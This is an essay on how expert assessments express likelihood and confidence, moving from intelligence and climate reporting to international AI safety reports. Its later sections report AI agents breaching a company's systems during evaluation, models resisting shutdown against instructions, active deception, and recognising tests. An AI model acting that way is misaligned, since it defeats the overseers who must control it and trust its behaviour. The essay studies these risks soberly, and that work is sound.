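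In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online each answered ten political forecasting questions and rated their estimates on the three kinds of confidence. They gave all three the same score only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the scores differed by at least three points on a five-point scale. The differences followed a pattern, as in the question about Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the 2016 election, where participants tended to report unusually good evidence and little chance of changing their minds, but also more room than usual for reasonable disagreement.

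These results are good evidence that people can tell the three ideas apart, even without training. They are weaker evidence for replacing a single rating, because no group in the first experiment saw "moderate confidence" for comparison. The professionals also did not estimate the probability themselves. Someone who read "75 percent" and "little reliable evidence" may have opposed the raid because they took the probability to be lower than 75 percent, which would mean they conflated probability with the reliability of the evidence.

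### Whether readers keep the two apart

In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) directly tested whether readers conflate likelihood and confidence. They ran two experiments, the first with 481 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, and the second with 624. If readers treat the scales as separate, a lower confidence level should widen the range of probabilities they infer without shifting its midpoint. For example, someone who reads "likely" as 60–80% when the stated confidence is high might read it as 50–90% when the stated confidence is low.

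The confidence terms moved the range more than they changed its width, for both analysts and non-experts. In the 2018 survey, IPCC authors' ranges also moved when the confidence rating changed. As with the IPCC's terms, part of the shift may be sensible, unless the analyst already allowed for weak sources when choosing "likely".

Many participants also struggled with the probability words alone. Irwin and Mandel asked for best estimates and upper and lower bounds at slightly different times. About a quarter of the experts and more than half of the non-experts gave inconsistent answers for "likely" and "unlikely". Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, found that 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets did not fully follow the official meanings of English probability terms, most of which came from the British yardstick.

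Nobody appears to have tested a way to stop readers conflating likelihood with confidence when they read the IPCC's terms, but Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, tested several with intelligence reports. In the first two experiments, with 275 and 796 participants respectively, people read about three overseas military operations. One group saw only the probability and confidence terms, and a second also saw a table defining them. A third group saw a table whose numerical ranges varied with the confidence level, and a fourth saw such a range printed next to the probability term.

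The numbers helped people understand the probability words, but none of the formats helped them interpret confidence. People did not reflect it correctly in the width of their ranges or in their decisions about the operations. This casts doubt on whether the IPCC could convey the strength of its evidence by adjusting the numbers beside "likely". Explaining where the analysts' uncertainty came from worked better in one of the two experiments that included it, bringing 510 participants' approval of an operation more closely into line with the confidence level. British analysts already have to provide such an explanation.

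### Food safety: one probability for everything

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on risks in food. Its 2018 guidance on uncertainty analysis largely follows the argument for expressing uncertainty as a single number. Assessors first define the question precisely and list the sources of uncertainty. They then judge the combined effect of as many of these as they can and express it as a probability or a range of probabilities. They do not add a confidence level, because the result should already include doubts about the data and models.

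Suppose a calculation gives a 98% chance that children's exposure to some additive is below the safe limit, assuming that a survey of their diets is accurate. The assessors think there is a 10% chance that the survey missed a popular snack, which would reduce the figure to 60%. The overall probability is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%

and this is the figure they would report. If they used words as well, they would call it "very likely" instead of "extremely likely".

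EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* includes a table of likelihood terms adapted from the IPCC's. The comparison in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives EFSA's ranges as 66–90% for "likely", 90–95% for "very likely", 95–99% for "extremely likely" and 99–100% for "almost certain". Unlike the IPCC's, these ranges do not overlap. EFSA also acknowledges the evidence that people misunderstand such terms when they appear without numbers.

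An EFSA conclusion uses only one scale, so readers cannot confuse it with a second. But an official who sees only "94%" does not learn about the doubtful survey, so the list of uncertainties still matters. EFSA also accepts that assessors cannot quantify every uncertainty. They have to describe whatever they left out, and the probability then depends on their assumptions about it. If they leave out a large uncertainty, readers again have a probability and a separate account of its weaknesses.

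### Biodiversity: a grid without probabilities

IPBES, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate. Its authors rely mainly on four confidence terms, which they choose by rating the evidence and the agreement behind a finding:

| | Less or weaker evidence | More or better evidence |
|---|---|---|
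| **High agreement** | Established but incomplete | Well established |
| **Low agreement** | Inconclusive | Unresolved |

The IPBES scale is close to the grid that Moss and Schneider gave the IPCC in 2000, but it uses "unresolved" instead of "competing explanations" and "inconclusive" instead of "speculative". IPBES thus took what the IPCC's first guidance had treated as a supplement or a fallback and made it a main scale.

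The grid distinguishes missing evidence ("inconclusive") from conflicting evidence ("unresolved"), which a single confidence level does not. Readers need the definitions because the two words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech.

In its 2019 global assessment, IPBES gave a tentative estimate that 10% of insect species are threatened with extinction and rated it "established but incomplete". Readers can tell that the evidence is limited, but not how likely it is that the true share is 5% or 20%. For many questions about ecosystems, nobody could calculate that probability, so the grid lets authors report what they know without inventing one. The grid is less useful to someone weighing the cost of protecting insects against the chance of losing them.

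### Borrowers and a comparison

Canada's 2019 national climate report adopted the IPCC's terms unchanged, according to changingclimate.ca's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (Chang, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) recommends a simpler scheme for TOAR, an international assessment of ozone in the lower atmosphere. The scheme has one scale of "certainty", on which a trend gets "very high certainty" if a result at least as strong would arise by chance no more than 1% of the time.

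The other designs differ mainly in what they ask readers to keep apart:

| Design | What it separates | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 203 | Probability and confidence, in different sentences | Weak. The National Intelligence University reported continuing confusion. |
| British yardstick and confidence rating | Probability, and the soundness and stability of the analysis, with an explanation | Indirect. Explaining the source of uncertainty helped in one of Duke's experiments. |
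| Friedman and Zeckhauser's proposal | Probability, reliability of evidence, range of opinion and responsiveness | Two experiments show that people can distinguish them, but not that decisions improve. |
| EFSA | One overall probability, and a description of whatever it leaves out | Mainly theoretical. A single scale rules out conflation, but readers still misread the words. |
| IPBES | Evidence and agreement, usually without a probability | No direct test on readers is known. |

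## How international AI assessments state uncertainty, 2024 to 2026

Two international groups of experts now assess AI for governments. Like the IPCC, both have to convey how probable a risk is and how much evidence supports that judgement. One group writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which began with a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. The group published an interim report in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, shorter updates late that year and a second edition in February 2026. The other group is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. Its *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026.

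### The International AI Safety Report

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of tasks. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Governments negotiate the text of an IPCC summary, but not of this report. The advisers comment on drafts, the writers decide what to change, and the chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has final responsibility.

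Bengio and colleagues define neither a likelihood scale nor a confidence scale in their introduction or their sections on biological weapons and loss of control. The glossary has an entry for "evidence dilemma" but none for "confidence" or "agreement". They use the word "likely", but its strength seems to vary. They write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", a forecast that some economists would dispute. They also write that safeguards "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents", which is close to certain with almost a billion people using AI.

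The first edition had a similar problem. *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* (Milmo, 2025) quotes its forecast that AI's impact on jobs will "likely be profound". Defining "likely" would not help much, because nobody could establish later whether the impact had been profound. The InterAcademy Council criticised the IPCC in 2010 for giving ratings to statements this vague.

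Bengio and colleagues end their account of each risk with the evidence gaps, the steps that might reduce the risk and the difficulties for policymakers, but they do not rate each finding. They also compare the evidence for different risks in general terms. Harms from AI-generated media, for example, now have "robust empirical evidence", while the case for some future risks depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. "Robust" is also the IPCC's highest rating for evidence, but Bengio and colleagues leave it undefined and apply it to a whole group of risks.

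### Biological misuse: what "could not rule out" leaves open

AI systems now match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In one study, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. But Bengio and colleagues add that "substantial uncertainty remains about how these capabilities affect risk in practice", since a would-be attacker still faces material barriers.

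Researchers try to measure the practical effect with "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Earlier studies found little or no effect. A more recent one found that systems without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with stand-in tasks. Bengio and colleagues call this evidence "mixed", but they note that the earlier studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants and tested weaker AI. The results may therefore differ because the models improved rather than because the findings conflict, and a rating of "low agreement" alone would not show this.

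In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they "could not rule out" that the models would help novices develop such weapons. This phrase gives no probability, so a company could use it whether it put the chance at 1% or 50%. The IPCC's Working Group I also gave no probability in 2007 when it wrote that high values of climate sensitivity "cannot be excluded".

The companies' explanations concern the evidence more than the probability. OpenAI described its safeguards as precautionary and said that it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic's tests did not show that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's danger threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would. Precautions are reasonable when the evidence is weak and the possible harm is severe, but readers cannot tell from the precautions alone how large the companies thought the risk was.

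Further research may not resolve the uncertainty about the risk soon. Laws and weapons treaties restrict what researchers can test, so they often study harmless procedures that require similar skills. Governments classify some of the relevant data, and evaluators withhold some results. A government considering whether to wait for better evidence needs to know about these obstacles, because they affect what Friedman and Zeckhauser call responsiveness to new information. Bengio and colleagues describe the obstacles but do not estimate how much of the uncertainty will remain. They also say it is unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk, so readers do not know which way to adjust the results.

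### Loss of control: firm about today, open about the future

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They write that "expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it could lead to human extinction. Bengio and colleagues call it "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

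Bengio and colleagues state without qualification that current AI systems lack the capabilities needed to undermine human control. For example, these systems cannot yet carry out complex plans over long periods. Bengio and colleagues divide their uncertainty about future systems into three conditions. A system would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

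This division helps to explain why experts disagree so widely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one expert gives each condition a 30% chance, assuming that the others are already met, and another expert gives each a 70% chance. Their overall probabilities are

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3%

A moderate disagreement about each condition thus becomes a nearly thirteenfold disagreement about the outcome. If experts gave an estimate for each condition, readers could see where most of the disagreement came from.

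Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about future capabilities, AI behaviour and how people will deploy the systems. Roger Jones had wanted IPCC authors to give reasons of this kind. But "some experts" could mean a handful of people or half the field, and readers can't tell which from the passage.

### Where the authors give numbers

Bengio and colleagues report some probabilities for the pace of AI progress. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", who are skilled general forecasters. On the IPCC's scale, a 20% chance is "unlikely" and an 8% chance is "very unlikely". Bengio and colleagues report both medians instead of averaging them, so readers can see the disagreement.

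Readers can also check some of the forecasts, which they couldn't do with a statement that AI "could" improve quickly. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the best score had already reached 88% by mid-2026, on a set that includes harder problems. The forecast may still have been reasonable, because a 50% chance by 2030 includes some chance of getting there early. Readers would need many such forecasts to tell whether the experts systematically underestimate AI.

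Bengio and colleagues address the broader question of where AI will be in 2030 with four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four "plausible" and report little consensus on which is most probable. Each scenario comes with an account of how it might happen. Kandlikar and colleagues similarly advised IPCC authors to set out the arguments on each side of an ambiguous trend. A planner who gave each scenario a 25% chance would be adding a judgement the experts had not made.

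### The evidence dilemma

Both groups use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of making decisions about AI before there is strong evidence of its effects. Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, the harm may come first. The dilemma is sharper for AI than for many other subjects because the systems change so fast that a study may be out of date by the time it is published.

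The term "evidence dilemma" describes the situation of policymakers and does not distinguish between findings. It applies to AI-enabled fraud, biological misuse and loss of control, but the value of waiting for more evidence differs greatly among them. Better records could reveal within a year or two how common AI-enabled fraud is. Evidence on biological misuse is harder to collect because the decisive experiments may be illegal. For the most severe forms of loss of control, the only conclusive evidence might be the disaster itself.

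### The UN panel's Preliminary Report

The UN panel has a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. Its members first met in March 2026 and took three months to produce the report, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. IPCC authors who had much longer to write their special reports still told Janzwood that lack of time was their main obstacle to using the scales consistently.

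The panel defines no likelihood or confidence terms, although a United Nations press release quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, as saying that the report puts AI's uneven benefits into "a shared scientific language". The panel's ordinary words can be ambiguous. For instance, it writes that AI models "are capable of active deception" and, in the next item, that they "may understand when they are being tested". The "may" could mean that the evidence is weaker, or that only some models do this.

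The panel also makes conditional forecasts without saying how likely the condition is. It cites research showing that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If this continues, it writes, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. A system that can now handle a task that takes a person 30 minutes could, after two years, handle one that takes about 5 hours if the length doubles every seven months, or 32 hours if it doubles every four.

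Its closest equivalent to a set of low confidence ratings is section 4.1, which lists subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

| Subject | What the panel reports |
|---|---|
| Productivity | Forecasts differ because they make different assumptions about adoption and new tasks. |
| Jobs | Economies can create new work, but it may not be good or widely available. |
| Chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors | AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the actual extent of the risk is poorly understood. |
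| Environment | Standard measurements across AI's life cycle are lacking. |
| Supply chain | The full impacts need further investigation. |
| Governance | There is little evidence on how well existing measures work. |
| Individuals and society | Studies provide snapshots but do not follow the cumulative effects. |

The short explanations are useful because they show that the uncertainties have different remedies. Economists could examine one another's assumptions about productivity, but closing the environmental gap requires better data. Criterion B in the IPCC's guidance covers statements like the one about chemical and biological misuse, which gives a direction of change but not its size.

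However, the panel describes the list as examples, so readers cannot infer that the panel is confident about everything left off it. Loss of control is not on the list, although elsewhere the panel calls keeping AI agents controllable an unsolved problem. Under the IPCC's rules, by contrast, a likelihood given without a confidence rating implies at least high confidence.

### Agreement with a whole report

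The panel states in its disclaimer that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". The rule is practical for 40 people with three months to write a report, because a member with one objection does not have to block publication or resign.

But the rule covers the report as a whole, while the IPCC's agreement rating applies to a single finding. There could be "broad" agreement if each member objects to one minor point, or if 15 of them reject the same major conclusion. American and British intelligence agencies have to report important disagreements, so that readers know which judgement is in dispute.

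In one case the panel describes disagreement in more detail. It cites a large survey in which the median US forecast for productivity growth by 2030 was about 1.2% a year, rising to between 1.9% and 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. According to a footnote, most of the disagreement was within scenarios rather than between them. Experts who agreed on how fast AI would advance could still disagree about its economic effects, so better forecasts of AI capabilities would not resolve most of the disagreement.

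The panel describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity in the main text but as productivity growth in the footnote, and some of that growth would presumably occur without AI. Adding a probability or a confidence rating would not resolve the inconsistency, because readers first need to know what the number measures.

The two international reports are not fully independent of each other. Yoshua Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, while Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advised on the first report and sit on the UN panel. The panel also cites Bengio and colleagues repeatedly, including for its account of the evidence dilemma. When both reports reach the same conclusion, the evidence for it may therefore be no stronger than if only one had reached it.

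Neither report sets out a procedure for choosing uncertainty words. Bengio and colleagues say they identify evidence gaps where uncertainty is high, and they explain how reviewers comment on drafts. The UN panel promises wider consultation, thematic briefs and another annual report in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. Its list of next steps does not include common terms for likelihood or confidence.

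### The September brief: what happened and what might follow

The UN panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel summarised the brief in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*.

According to the press release, the brief separates what the incident showed from what could happen later. On the incident, Bengio says that three conditions came together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what developers or users intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The brief then examines how the same mechanisms could cause more serious harm with more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the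 lack of a prediction as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

This is a sensible way to handle a single incident. One case can show that something is possible, but to estimate how often it will happen, researchers also need to know how many times it could have happened and did not. If there had been one incident in 100 comparable tests, the formula used earlier for the unexamined coin would put the chance of an incident in the next test at 2/102, or about 2%. With one incident in 10,000 tests, the chance would be 2/10,002, or about 0.02%. The real calculation would be harder because AI agents and their safeguards keep changing.

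The brief seems to contradict the earlier finding by Bengio and colleagues that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, partly because the systems in question were newer and partly because the definitions differ. The UN panel's definition covers any case in which people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Under the stricter definition used by Bengio and colleagues, regaining control would have to be extremely costly or impossible. People did stop the 2026 incident, so it could be a warning sign under the stricter definition and at least a partial loss of control under the UN panel's. Two experts who both called loss of control "unlikely" might therefore be talking about different events.

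### METR's judgement of Anthropic's risk report

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has separated likelihood from confidence more clearly than either international group, although it too used ordinary words. In October 2026 it published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

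METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". These judgements are compatible because METR relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or evidence of alignment, and even a misaligned model cannot cause a catastrophe if it is not capable enough.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose the chance that a model is misaligned is somewhere between 1% and 50%, and a misaligned model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then between 0.001% and 0.05%, which is low even though nobody has ruled out misalignment. If a more capable misaligned model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is between 0.1% and 5%, and the poor evidence about misalignment becomes important. METR's explanation thus helps readers judge when its best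 guess might no longer hold.

An earlier review shows why it helps to state both judgements. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's February 2026 claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. That conclusion is only about the quality of the argument, so the risk could still be very low. In October, METR also gave its best guess about the risk itself.

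The October review has its own limits as a model for other assessors. It does not define "low" numerically, and the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of catastrophe matters a great deal. METR also based part of its view on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, so outsiders can follow the reasoning but cannot check all of the evidence. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

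## Should AI assessments adopt a two-layer vocabulary?

People who call for an "IPCC for AI" usually have in mind the IPCC's organisation, such as who appoints the experts, how often they report and whether governments approve the text, and pay much less attention to its uncertainty language. Nobody appears to have proposed in print that either international AI group adopt a two-layer vocabulary, which states how probable something is and, separately, how well supported that judgement is, or to have published a case against it. But several writers have proposed parts of the idea or described problems that affect it.

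### Proposals so far

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) recommended splitting the work between two reports. The UN would run a slow, broad process with heavy government involvement, as the IPCC does, and independent scientists would write a yearly report on the most advanced AI. They recommended no scale for likelihood or confidence, but they warned that when policymakers help with drafting, political interests can dilute the findings, especially in uncertain areas such as "assigning likelihoods to future scenarios". For this reason, they wanted the independent scientists to do the forecasting.

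This argument is about who should assign probabilities, and it leaves open whether anyone should. It is also weaker now, because governments do not approve the text of either international AI report.

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a researcher at the UN University, argued in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) that the UN panel needs a way of evaluating risk that it can repeat every year. Otherwise, she argued, nobody could tell whether AI policies were working. A fixed vocabulary could be part of that method, although she did not suggest one.

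The panel may be fairly free to choose its own terms. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and passed a vague resolution instead. But this also leaves nobody outside the panel clearly responsible for making it use its terms consistently.

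*AIS terminology proposal*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, recommends the IPCC's likelihood terms, but not its confidence scale, to AI safety researchers, mainly for writing aimed at the public. The main objection it considers is that estimates of AI risk can be too extreme for the terms to distinguish. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything up to 1%, so it would describe both a 0.5% and a 0.005% chance of catastrophe, although the first is a hundred times larger. The author replies that such extreme estimates probably need numbers anyway, which seems right. The IPCC's terms have been used for a long time, but readers in every country tested have misread them, which weakens the post's claim that they are "battle-tested".

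In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) proposed a full two-layer scheme, but for tests of individual AI systems. Their "AI Risk Report Card" lists how severe a harm is, how much the results vary by chance and how strong the knowledge behind the assessment is.

Researchers tested a language model that ranked the CVs of equally qualified Black and white men. They counted an outcome as discriminatory if one group's selection rate was less than 80% of the other's, a common legal rule of thumb. This happened in about 55% of cases, with a range of 54 to 57% to allow for chance variation. When they lowered the threshold to 67%, discrimination occurred in only 21% of cases. The definition of discrimination therefore affected the result far more than chance did, which the 54 to 57% range alone doesn't show.

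Wilson and colleagues' sample card shows only the 54 to 57% range, beside a note that the knowledge is weak. It then combines "moderate harm" and "high uncertainty" into a single verdict of "very high risk". Someone who reads only the verdict cannot tell whether the danger is great or the knowledge is poor, a confusion that a two-layer scheme should prevent. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the card is useful.

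AI developers have a similar problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that developers systematically assess how much confidence a safety case deserves. It also reports "very significant difficulties" in obtaining credible numbers, and its authors knew of no standard guidelines for these assessments.

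### Three AI findings under the IPCC's rules

A more direct test is to apply the IPCC's criteria A to F, which match the precision of a statement to the state of knowledge, to findings about AI. Neither international group has done this. The ratings in the table are illustrations, and a full author team could reasonably choose others:

| Finding | Criterion | Evidence and agreement | What authors could publish |
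|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents can complete much longer software tasks than a few years ago. | B | Medium evidence, high agreement | High confidence |
| The length of these tasks has doubled every four to seven months. | D | Medium evidence, medium agreement | Medium confidence |
| It will at least double again in the next year. | E | Medium evidence, high agreement | Likely |
| AI models from mid-2025 gave novices modest help with laboratory tasks. | E | Medium evidence, medium agreement | Likely (medium confidence) |
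| Current AI lowers the expertise needed for biological misuse, by an unknown amount. | B | Limited evidence, medium agreement | The two ratings only |
| AI causes a severe loss of control by the end of 2031. | A | Limited evidence, low agreement | The two ratings only |

### Longer tasks for AI agents

The growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete is the easiest finding to rate because researchers have measured it. The United Nations panel bases its doubling time on one study of certain software tasks, so the evidence is medium rather than robust. Confidence that task length is growing should still be high, because the direction of the trend is hardly in dispute. Confidence in the doubling time should be lower, because a different selection of tasks could change it.

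At the reported rates, tasks would become between 3.3 and 8 times as long in a year. A team that doubted whether this pace would last could make the weaker claim that the length will at least double. That claim would be true even if the doubling time rose to twelve months, so the team might have enough confidence to call it "likely".

This evidence does not show that agents could take over a programmer's job for weeks at a time. The UN panel notes that AI systems still have trouble with complex or multi-step projects. Authors would have to rate the claim about programmers' jobs separately, and probably lower. A single trend can thus support several findings with different ratings, which a sentence about "rapid progress" would not distinguish.

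### AI help for novices in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 could use the internet without AI. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested what they could do when nothing blocked their answers.

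| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit of AI for novices. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

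The researchers then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. The group with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

A probability of 85.5% is "likely" on the IPCC's scale. The evidence comes from a well-designed trial, but the estimate depends on an unplanned analysis, and earlier studies of AI's help with biology had mixed results. Medium confidence therefore seems fair. Under a strict reading of the IPCC's rules, authors would have to drop "likely". Under the looser reading, they could publish "likely (medium confidence)", but the IPCC's own experts interpreted such pairings inconsistently.

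Governments care more about what current AI could do for someone trying to make a weapon. The trial by Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. AI has also improved a lot since then. The trial therefore supports a statement about the direction of the effect today, but provides little basis for estimating its size.

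This finding is the best argument for rating the evidence. A hurried official might take "no significant difference" to mean that the risk is low. The label "limited evidence" would at least warn the official that nobody has measured the risk well enough to conclude that.

### Severe loss of control

Here "severe" means that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, as in Bengio and colleagues' definition. The table adds a deadline so that readers could eventually check the finding.

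The UN panel reports that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. These results are good evidence that the problem is real, but much weaker evidence of how often such behaviour would lead to a severe loss of control outside the laboratory, where none has yet occurred. Since experts also disagree widely about the probability of such a loss, the finding belongs under criterion A.

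Authors would therefore publish "limited evidence, low agreement" and explain what the outcome depends on, but they could not give a probability or even a confidence level. The rules would allow a probability for the length of software tasks but not for the outcome that could do the most damage.

The authors could still have high confidence that no reliable method of control exists for highly autonomous systems. They could rate that finding separately, as Mastrandrea and colleagues advise when one finding depends on another.

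### Does reporting the tails solve the problem?

A defender of the IPCC's scheme could reply that it already deals with improbable disasters. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report the tails, the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, using numbers when they can and words when they can't.

The rules would not keep loss of control out of a report, because authors can report an extreme outcome without assigning it a likelihood. The IPCC did this in 2021 when it warned of a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres.

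The comparison with sea-level rise is less helpful for the missing probability. The sea-level assessment described much of the distribution, including a likely range and model projections that someone planning a sea wall can use. Nobody has comparable projections for loss of control, so there is no middle of the range from which to judge how far out in the tail the disaster lies.

A description in words also has to be included in the summary, and low ratings were rare in the summaries of the IPCC's special reports. An AI assessment that borrowed the IPCC's scales would need an additional rule that its most serious findings stay in the summary, however weak the evidence.

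### Asking experts for numbers

The IPCC lets authors base a likelihood on formal expert elicitation, so an AI assessment could ask experts for the missing probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this for 24 kinds of AI risk, with 272 experts from 37 countries.

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's answers and reasons and can change their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something less measurable, such as democracy.

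| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe if current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI that conflicts with human goals | about 17% | 9% |

These numbers are more useful to a planner than "limited evidence, low agreement". On the IPCC's scale, mitigations would move the last risk from "unlikely" to "very unlikely". But this is not the probability of a severe loss of control, because the survey would count an AI system that caused $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe even if its operators then shut it down.

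The averages also conceal how much the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9 to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, but this shows only how precisely they estimated the average. If half of 120 experts answered 1% and the other half 42%, the average would again be 21.5%, and its 95% interval would run from about 18 to 25%, although nobody gave an answer in that range. Saeri and colleagues say that the real experts differed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so an assessment that used such a survey would need to report the spread of answers.

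Nor can readers simply add up the results. Even with mitigations, every one of the 24 risks had at least a 5% average probability of catastrophe. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%

or more. If the same few events would trigger all of them, it could be as low as 12%, the highest single figure. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask about the combined probability and that the risks are probably connected.

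It is also unclear how accurate such estimates are. Before the biology trial, Hong and colleagues had experts and skilled forecasters predict how many participants would finish the core tasks. They predicted 27% with AI and 12% without, but the actual rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, so they greatly overestimated AI's practical help. Experts may have underestimated AI's performance on FrontierMath, so shifting every estimate in the same direction would not correct their errors.

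The method of elicitation can also hide useful disagreement. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a framework for assessing AI systems in which assessors revise their estimates through a Delphi-based process, partly to reduce extreme differences. This is sensible when an assessor has misunderstood the question, but if assessors differ because they hold rival theories of how AI will behave, bringing their numbers together would remove information that a government needs. The framework partly prevents this in its more advanced models by having assessors state their starting assumptions.

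### Agreement depends on whom the authors ask

IPCC authors judge agreement mainly from published research. Little research has been published on many questions about future AI, so AI assessors would have to rely more on experts' opinions. Their agreement rating would then depend on which experts they chose.

Two sets of forecasts from 2026 show how large the effect can be. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median answers, assuming this happens this century, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

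The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The gap is partly due to the different milestones, since AI could replace AI researchers long before it outperformed professionals in every other office job. But the AI Futures Project considers it quite possible that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks within about a year. Beating top experts looks at least as hard as beating 90th-percentile professionals, so the two groups clearly expect very different things. The six months between the forecasts may also explain some of the gap, since AI advanced quickly in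 that time.

An assessment that consulted both groups would report "low agreement". One that consulted only the AI Futures Project could report "high agreement" on 2027, while one that relied on the earlier medians would place the arrival of very capable AI around mid-century. Readers could not tell from the word "agreement" whose views had been used unless the assessment named them.

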